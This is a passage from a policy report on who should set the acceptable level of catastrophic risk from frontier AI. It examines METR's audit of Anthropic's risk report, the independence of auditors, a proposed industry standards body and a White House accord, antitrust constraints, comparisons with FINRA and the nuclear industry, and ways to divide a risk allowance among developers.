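METR also compared Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a doubling" is accurate for 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a much lower figure. METR concluded that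 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

No poll, assembly or outside panel could have discovered this. It is the best evidence so far that inside access is worth having. METR found it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a lot to lose from criticism.

### Who decided what followed

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra reads the report and Anthropic's safety framework as showing that the company had crossed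 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. That basis leaves open whether the company had misjudged the situation in August.

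Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings. Prospective shareholders, who stood to profit from the acceleration, may therefore have had a stronger legal claim to an accurate account of it than the public exposed to the danger.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged when it was met, and chose how to respond under a framework that it can amend. METR could publish a disagreement, but it couldn't require a safeguard or hold back a model. Anthropic may well have been right to pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, but METR could not have ordered the pause and cannot prolong it.

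The August report shows what an auditor with more authority might have changed. If METR had been able to rule that Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold, the company's obligations under its own framework could have begun months earlier. But METR would still have been enforcing Anthropic's standard, and someone else would have to judge whether a doubling was the right threshold for concern.

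### Seeing the evidence and showing it

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington research organisation Brookings, discusses how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised access. Its title states the main weakness of these arrangements. METR's assessment shows why the problem is hard, because METR saw the evidence but nearly everyone else has only METR's opinion of it. The published data are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so readers most needed the redacted material on the question the assessment was meant to answer. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

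Access also doesn't guarantee that the evaluators ran the right tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

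Developers reply that they can't publish everything that bears on safety. Anthropic says some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment, saying the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a better argument than most appeals to confidentiality. If a rival could use the redacted pages to speed up its own research, publishing them would worsen the race that METR was trying to measure. But the same pages may also be worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which decides what to remove. A reader can't tell whether the company hid a particular figure to slow down the industry or to protect its lead.

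The argument is also weaker when the person asking is not a competitor. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly accepts METR's conclusions, acknowledges that the redactions make the work hard to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Letting a few legislators read the report in a closed room would be far less dangerous than publishing it, and they represent some of the people who bear the risk, although committees do leak and a British one has no authority over most of Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

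Two evaluators have won the right to disclose restrictions on their work, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research secured a similar right from OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

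Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable, either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The subject probably explains some of the difference, since a method for training models faster is worth more to a rival than a description of how agents might misbehave. Even so, a neutral referee who could read the redacted and unredacted versions and overrule unnecessary redactions would do more for public trust than another promise of access.

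### Payment, friendship and the next invitation

METR has tried harder than most auditors to avoid depending on the companies it examines. It is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models, for research as well as evaluations.

Auditors probably depend on developers more for access than for payment. An evaluator of frontier models has little to study if developers stop inviting it, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also had some control over the work. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. That check would have been the assessment's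 closest test of whether the company's use of resources matched its stated priorities.

People also move between auditors and AI companies. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under accountancy standards, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic altogether.

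An auditor can disclose a job offer from a company more easily than an outlook it shares with that company. METR helped to develop the idea of capability thresholds, and many developers built their safety frameworks on it. METR now judges companies by a kind of policy it helped to invent, so it may be slower than an outsider to notice if the whole approach is inadequate. It could also be biased towards too much worry. METR exists because its staff take the loss of control over AI seriously, and someone who thinks that danger is fanciful might distrust it for that reason.

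The record so far is fairly reassuring about METR's independence from Anthropic. METR told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and told the public in November that the company had understated its own acceleration. An evaluator protecting its relationship with the company would probably not have published either finding. But neither finding stopped a release, and a recommendation that cost Anthropic billions of dollars would be a harder test for both organizations.

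Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so an evaluation that delayed a popular model could hurt its own clients. Accountancy had a similar problem with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

A developer that can choose its auditor can also shop for a lenient one. Suppose the evidence on a model is ambiguous, and each auditor has a 60% chance of finding it too dangerous to release. If the developer privately asks four auditors who judge independently and publishes only the most favorable result, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one approval, even if all four are honest. A lack of auditing standards makes this easier, because outsiders can't readily tell whether an auditor's method is lenient or just different.

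Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers assign auditors and set their fees, so that no auditor depends on pleasing one company. A register of every audit begun, including abandoned ones, would expose developers who shop around for a favorable auditor. Accreditation could confirm that auditors are competent and free of serious conflicts of interest, as long as developers don't control the accrediting body. Waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at companies they have examined would address part of the staffing problem, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. The common fund might also pay for larger audit teams, but it would have to guarantee access too, since a developer could otherwise accept an auditor but withhold the data.

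Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company deserves some credit for raising the issue, but it has an obvious interest in how governments set up these arrangements.

### How auditors do on the five tests

Auditors have less public authorisation than an assembly or even a good poll. Developers invited METR and Accenture in, and nobody who would suffer in a catastrophe chose them. METR does some work for public bodies, including a contract to advise the European AI Office, but that contract is for technical help and doesn't authorise METR to decide what risk Europeans should run.

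METR is more independent than a company's own staff but less independent than a bank supervisor, whose post doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. Accenture falls further short of that standard because of its commercial interests. OpenAI's evaluators will have conflict-of-interest rules, but they too had to negotiate the subjects and terms of their work with the company.

The auditors' great strength is their competence. METR found faults in a risk argument that most readers would have accepted, and it carefully stated how far off its own estimates might be. Still, two and a half people can't examine everything a frontier developer does, and Gyges is right to call METR understaffed for the job Amodei described.

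METR also gives detailed public reasons and lists the ways it could be wrong. Redactions stop critics from checking the most important of these, so METR only partly passes this test, mostly through no fault of its own. Anthropic changed its public account within a week of METR's assessment, which suggests that published criticism can have some effect, although the company had its own reasons to update a securities filing.

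Auditors can't bind a developer directly, but they can make existing law easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and the state would struggle to discover most violations without someone inside the company. An evaluator with the right to report what it saw could supply the evidence. However, a company that expects to spend $1 billion on evaluation could easily pay a fine of that size.

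## Could an industry body set the limit?

Auditors today check each developer against a standard that the developer wrote. An industry body could write one standard for all developers and perhaps punish those that broke it. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation. The industry runs or funds it, and it writes and applies rules for its members, sometimes under a state regulator. Frontier developers have had a loose association since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 three of them were planning something stronger.

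### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. It holds workshops, publishes short papers on subjects such as safety testing, and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million with money from its founders and charities. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, which is useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works against another's.

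The Forum can't hold back a member's model. It also sets no common risk tolerance, so a member could triple the risk it accepts without exceeding a shared limit.

The Frontier Model Forum discusses limits most fully in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief that compares four kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | What triggers action | The Forum's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The amount of computing used in training | Easy to measure, but misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
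| Risk | An estimated probability and severity of harm | The most direct link to effects on society, but hard to estimate |
| Capability | A dangerous ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen | An effective compromise, but misses how people use a model after release |
| Outcome | A finding that the model could uniquely enable a scenario that ends in intolerable harm | A promising compromise |

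The Forum says risk thresholds are harder to set for AI than for aviation because there is little historical data, AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and it is difficult to model how AI systems and people will affect each other. These reasons are fair, but the Forum doesn't discuss how much risk its members' capability thresholds should permit. The outcome approach, which it credits to Meta, depends heavily on the word "uniquely". If a model makes an attack ten times easier, but a determined group could have carried it out anyway, a developer might conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

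In the brief's only sentence on value trade-offs, the Forum says that setting risk thresholds will require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", which should involve "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". Elsewhere it lists developers, deployers and regulators among the actors in that lifecycle, but people who don't use AI have no obvious place in it. The Forum also connects these discussions only with risk thresholds, which it expects to become practical if estimates improve. Its members already made the same trade-offs when they chose their capability thresholds, so the discussion is overdue.

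### Hassabis's proposal and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the AI version would work:

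1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets people download it.
2. Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
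3. Once the tests have proved reliable, the United States requires frontier models to pass them before anyone can deploy them in the American market.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the developers.

Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would at first consult the companies when writing its tests. Later it would build its own secret tests, so that developers could not tune their models to pass them.

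Hassabis doesn't say how much risk a model could pose and still pass, or who would decide. He writes that some questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he means questions about economics, values and purpose that remain after the technical problems are solved. How much risk to accept from a model is also a question about values, and somebody has to answer it at the start.

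Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the state to have more power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he favoured a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. But Hassabis's plan advanced quickly. He described the signals from the Trump administration as very positive and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support. By then the White House was reviewing a version that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop.

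The government's part in the plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in a Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

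OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had launched.

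According to 李, SAFA's main functions would be to support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn developers' voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all the testing frontier models need.

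None of these functions explicitly involves setting a risk tolerance. Turning promises into practices comes closest, because SAFA's staff might have to decide what a word like Anthropic's "significantly" means for every member.

The possible leaders were well known and politically mixed. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Some of the other candidates had not yet been contacted. Before joining the government, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

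The candidates for scientific adviser also have conflicts of interest. One was Beth Barnes, who runs METR, so the head of an auditor might advise the body that decides which auditors are qualified. Another was Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know a great deal about AI risk, and it would be hard to find people with similar knowledge but no industry ties.

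### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, five days after the news about SAFA, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

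The text of the pledge takes up about a page and has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
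- An internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

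This is a reasonable outline of how to keep a company within a limit, but it doesn't specify one. A developer that accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe could set up all four layers and comply in full.

The Accord created no new legal requirement, as Mascellino points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about their own practices, so breaking a public pledge carries some legal risk, but a company that ignored the Accord would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's anger. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other". That would be difficult, since none of the four layers lets one company inspect another.

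The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, seemed to regard the matter as settled.

### When competitors agree to hold back

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared risk limit could count as one, because its purpose is to stop companies from selling products they would otherwise sell. Being meant for safety doesn't necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition was itself unreasonable.

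Some kinds of cooperation are legally much safer than others. Rivals can usually warn one another about a vulnerability. They can often agree on a common test, because courts weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. An agreement to release nothing above a certain level of risk is more open to legal challenge, and an agreement to slow development is probably the most open to it. The law is therefore most permissive about the parts of SAFA's work that do least to settle how much risk is acceptable.

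A company could legally adopt a strict limit on its own and hope that its rivals did the same, as long as they hadn't agreed to it. But Landemore and Tang used the stag hunt to argue that a company will slow down only if it is confident that its rivals will too. A court might treat the assurances that give companies this confidence as evidence of collusion.

Austin reports that developers had spent weeks calling antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The Accord endorses their regular meetings on standards, which Austin thinks looks like "a soft antitrust waiver". Companies can't rely on it, because the president's approval doesn't change the law, and state attorneys general or a rival company could still sue. The morning after the signing, the FTC chairman revealed that his agency was already investigating several signatories over possible harm to consumers. Earlier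 in September, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow AI down.

Austin suspects that the administration will tolerate self-regulation it likes and save antitrust enforcement for slowdowns it opposes. If so, the government could informally veto strict limits without taking responsibility for any limit. An act of Congress that protected safety agreements and required a regulator to approve them would be much better.

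### What makes FINRA and the nuclear institute work

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund it, but its power comes from the state. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA generally has to file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms, and expulsion puts them out of business. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. The SEC's supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust law.

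The SEC's oversight has mattered in practice. In 1994 two finance professors noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted certain prices for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high. In 1996 the SEC censured the dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police them, and the association gave outsiders a larger role in running it. The professors could find the problem in public price data, but most of the equivalent data on AI models is held inside the companies.

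The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has no such legal powers. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants spend a week or two inspecting each site every couple of years. The institute grades the plant and tells the company's chief executive the result. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has shared them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is humiliating.

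The companies also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires membership of the institute and has used its grades in setting premiums. Federal law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a large accident at any other owner's reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could ruin the rest.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator stepped in. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the owner's top executives soon left.

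| | FINRA | Nuclear institute | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms join | Federal law requires it | Insurance and pressure from other operators | Voluntarily |
| Who inspects | FINRA's own examiners | Teams that include other operators' staff | Outside auditors, perhaps SAFA itself |
| What a failing firm faces | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A bad grade and costlier insurance | Nothing announced |
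| Regulator behind it | The SEC | The NRC | None |

SAFA would start with few of these supports. Frontier developers have no mutual insurer, and no law makes one developer pay for another's catastrophe. But they share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster at one company might lead governments to restrict them all.

But peer review would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. In the institute's early years, most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so one company's engineers could help another run its plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would see the research that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. SAFA would therefore need inspectors who don't work for any member.

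The most serious gap is the lack of a regulator to oversee SAFA. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA is unlikely to get an equivalent overseer. The history of both older bodies supports the point about oversight. SAFA's prospects could change, because bills in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none has become law.

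### Judges in their own case

*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) objects that AI providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. SAFA would extend this practice from single companies to a group. A group can set a stricter limit than its members would alone, if each is willing to hold back as long as the others do, but it can also be as lax as its least careful member. Suppose three companies would accept yearly risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and each can veto any limit stricter than its own. They will settle on 1 in 1,000. The two more careful companies may keep their own limits, but they can loosen them to 1 in 1,000 and still say that they meet the industry standard.

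The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, who accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but companies have used standards bodies against competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that they were not immune from antitrust law.

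A limit on the whole industry's risk would make this conflict worse. Suppose SAFA's members capped their combined chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year and divided it equally. Five members would get 1 in 50,000 each. If five more companies joined, each share would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the original five would have to halve the risk from their models. They would then have a real safety reason to keep newcomers out, and doing so would also protect their profits.

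Developers of open models, which anyone can download, also have reason to be concerned. According to 李, the planners don't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-model developers, but these developers could fall under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide this. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board of his proposed body, but it isn't clear that SAFA will have any.

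Leaving companies out also limits how much safety SAFA could provide. Suppose four developers each pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, and three of them join SAFA and cut theirs to 1 in 10,000. The total falls from about 4 in 1,000 to 1.3 in 1,000, but the outsider now accounts for about three-quarters of what remains. Even if the members cut their own risk to zero, the total would still be 1 in 1,000.

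The most obvious omission is the public, which bears the risk. Nothing in the reported plans gives it a seat, a vote or a chance to comment. A person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum objected more cynically that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem.

### Why it might still be worth having

The companies have the best information. They know which tests their models nearly failed and which safeguards users got around. If three companies each recorded two similar near misses, each might dismiss its own as bad luck, but an industry body that saw all six could recognise a pattern.

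They could also act sooner than Congress. They don't need permission to write a common test or a rule for reporting incidents, and they can revise either after a few months. Hassabis suggested updating evaluations every quarter, which would be very fast for a regulator. This advantage is partly theoretical, since SAFA may take longer to launch than Hassabis had hoped a federally backed body would.

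The best argument for SAFA is probably that it would weaken companies' excuse for not committing to safeguards. Anthropic doesn't commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations unless others do too. If Google and OpenAI accepted them through SAFA, Anthropic would have much less reason not to commit, though rivals outside SAFA would still give members some excuse.

SAFA could also have leverage if hospitals, banks and government departments refused to buy models without its certificate, or if insurers charged developers of uncertified models more. Certified timber spread in roughly this way, but like the timber schemes, SAFA might be tempted to relax its standard to attract more members. Certification also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

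These arguments justify an industry body that tests models, collects incident reports and sets minimum precautions, but they give weaker support for letting it choose the risk tolerance.

### Keeping the companies' money away from the standard

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* gives the most detailed advice on design. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's article for the Council on Foreign Relations dates from July, when federal oversight still seemed likely. Two of the three held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three think a body like FINRA could work, but that trust in it will depend on the details.

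Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the investments the banks were selling. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public governors than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public governors' interests can change. For example, a governor who hopes to work for a developer may vote much as the developer would.

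They therefore want to separate three functions, in both structure and funding: defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", building shared testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. Companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks. But the people who write the definitions should receive no money from AI companies.

This is good advice, because the definition of "safe" contains the risk tolerance. Following it would require a large change to SAFA, whose founders seem to intend one organisation to write standards and perhaps run tests. Neutral money may be hard to find, since some of the wealthiest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. It would make the standard's writers more independent, but it wouldn't give them any authority from the public.

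Access also has to be guaranteed, and a membership contract could require each company to provide the same access for every frontier model, including those it never releases. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a certificate issued on one day isn't reliable evidence about a system that keeps changing, so the contract would have to cover major updates.

Their remaining concerns are about whether others would accept the result. The body would hold secrets about dangerous models from every leading company, making it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Mishandling those secrets could turn it into something like an arm of the intelligence services. Allied governments would hesitate to adopt standards from a body that American companies pay for. The public might not trust the body if it measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

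### SAFA and the five tests

SAFA has very little authorisation to set a limit. The White House reportedly told the companies to agree on standards first, and encouragement from an elected government provides some authorisation. But the administration didn't approve any limit, and it represents only a small share of the people at risk. A FINRA-style body under a federal regulator would be better authorised, because American voters could hold somebody responsible for its rules.

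SAFA would be less independent than any expert panel or auditor, since the companies it judges would create it and presumably pay for it. A chief executive from outside the industry would help only if its member companies couldn't dismiss that person for being too strict.

An industry body would be very good at judging what models can do, particularly if its members pooled their incident reports. But its staff might share the industry's assumptions, and it is unlikely to catch a mistake that every company makes.

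It is unknown whether SAFA would give public reasons for its standards. FINRA has to put its proposed rules out for comment. The nuclear institute keeps its grades secret, which probably makes plant managers more candid with inspectors but prevents people living nearby from seeing the grades. SAFA could publish its standards, the reasons for them and any dissent while keeping details of dangerous capabilities confidential.

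SAFA has more potential to bind developers than assemblies, panels or auditors do, because its members could give it power over themselves by contract. Suppose releasing a model two months early is worth $3 billion to a developer. California's fine of up to $1 million would hardly affect the decision, but the risk of losing a $5 billion deposit would. The contract would need protection from antitrust law. It would also need a long notice period, so that a member couldn't take back its deposit and leave just before releasing a model.

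## Could these sources work together, and what follows if they fall short?

A citizens' assembly could choose the limit and an industry body could bind developers to it, with help from experts and auditors. This division is the obvious one, since the industry body has a poor claim to choose the limit and the assembly, whose claim is better, can't enforce its choice. Several groups of researchers have proposed something like it, but each step after the public's decision gives somebody else a chance to change that decision.

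### Five steps from the public to a developer

A full scheme might work like this:

1. A public process, such as a citizens' assembly, chooses the highest yearly chance of a stated catastrophe that it will accept from the whole industry.
2. Experts work out how AI models could cause that catastrophe, and turn the number into thresholds that a developer can test.
3. Auditors check whether each developer is keeping to the thresholds.
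4. An industry body writes the thresholds into its members' contracts and penalises breaches.
5. A legislature later confirms the number, changes it or replaces the whole arrangement.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published proposal. It defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and says regulators should ideally set it through democratically legitimate processes. Experts then convert it into pairs of thresholds, one for how capable a model is and one for how well its safeguards must work once it is that capable. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Independent third parties vet the tests, and development stops if the safeguards fall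 short. Until there is a regulator, developers would set their own tolerance after consulting the public.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a University of Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo and colleagues also want public deliberation and governments, rather than companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies could then choose the cheapest safeguards that bring their models within that limit, while outside auditors checked the result and governments supplied information about potential attackers. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has determined how society should set the limit, and suggest surveying the people affected as a start.

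The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind Behrens and Özcan's comparison of industries, gives developers a larger role. Its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* recommends that government AI safety institutes and the industry develop thresholds together, with academics, civil society groups or the OECD contributing to the work or chairing it. CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* adds something like the last step, noting that nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries define thresholds internationally and that countries then adopt them through national regulation or treaties.

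*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) surveys some American politicians' plans to put parts of the chain into law. Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest developers continuously. A bill in the House of Representatives would have the government assign the testers who check a model before release. These plans would make experts and auditors much more powerful, but as Kornbluh describes them, none involves asking the public for a numerical risk tolerance.

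None of these proposals contains all five steps. This report adds having an assembly choose the number, enforcing it through an industry body's contracts, and dividing one allowance among rival developers. Campos and colleagues call a tolerance a risk "budget", but they divide it among the capabilities a developer works on, such as coding, rather than among developers.

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed would probably like the later steps. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 out of 2). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46). An industry contract could provide some enforcement, although less than a government could.

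### Sharing out one allowance

All the figures in this example are invented. An assembly accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI enables an attack that kills at least a million people. This limit covers the whole industry, in which five developers each make four major releases a year. If the 20 releases share the limit equally, each is allowed a 5 in a million chance.

Now suppose each developer applies the figure of 1 in 10,000 to each of its own releases. All five can truthfully say they use the assembly's figure. But twenty releases at 1 in 10,000 add up to a yearly chance of about 1 in 500, twenty times what the assembly accepted. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 2%, instead of 0.1%.

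Caputo and colleagues write that "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively", even though most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to specify what it covers. They also have to specify a time period, because a model stays dangerous for as long as people can use it. If each model stays in service for two years and adds a risk of 5 in a million each year, forty models are in service at once and the yearly total is 1 in 5,000. A model's share of the limit has to cover its whole life, which may be very long if anyone can download it.

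An equal share per release is only one way to divide the allowance.

| Way of sharing | Allowance in the example | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equally by release | 5 in a million per release | Developers call minor updates major releases to claim more shares |
| Equally by developer | 20 in a million a year for each | A company may set up a second company to get a second share |
| By auction | Whatever a developer can buy | The richest developer can shut out its rivals |
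| By expected public benefit | More for a model that finds medicines | Developers exaggerate the benefits |

The choice of sharing rule could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, so an industry body shouldn't make it. People outside the industry may also have strong views about what is fair. Someone who accepted the risk for the sake of new medicines may object if the highest bidder uses most of it to automate advertising. The assembly should therefore choose the sharing rule along with the number, or at least rule out the options it finds unfair.

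The assembly would also need to say whether the total stays fixed as the industry grows, because developers would probably ask for a larger total before they accepted smaller shares.

### Where the public's decision gets lost

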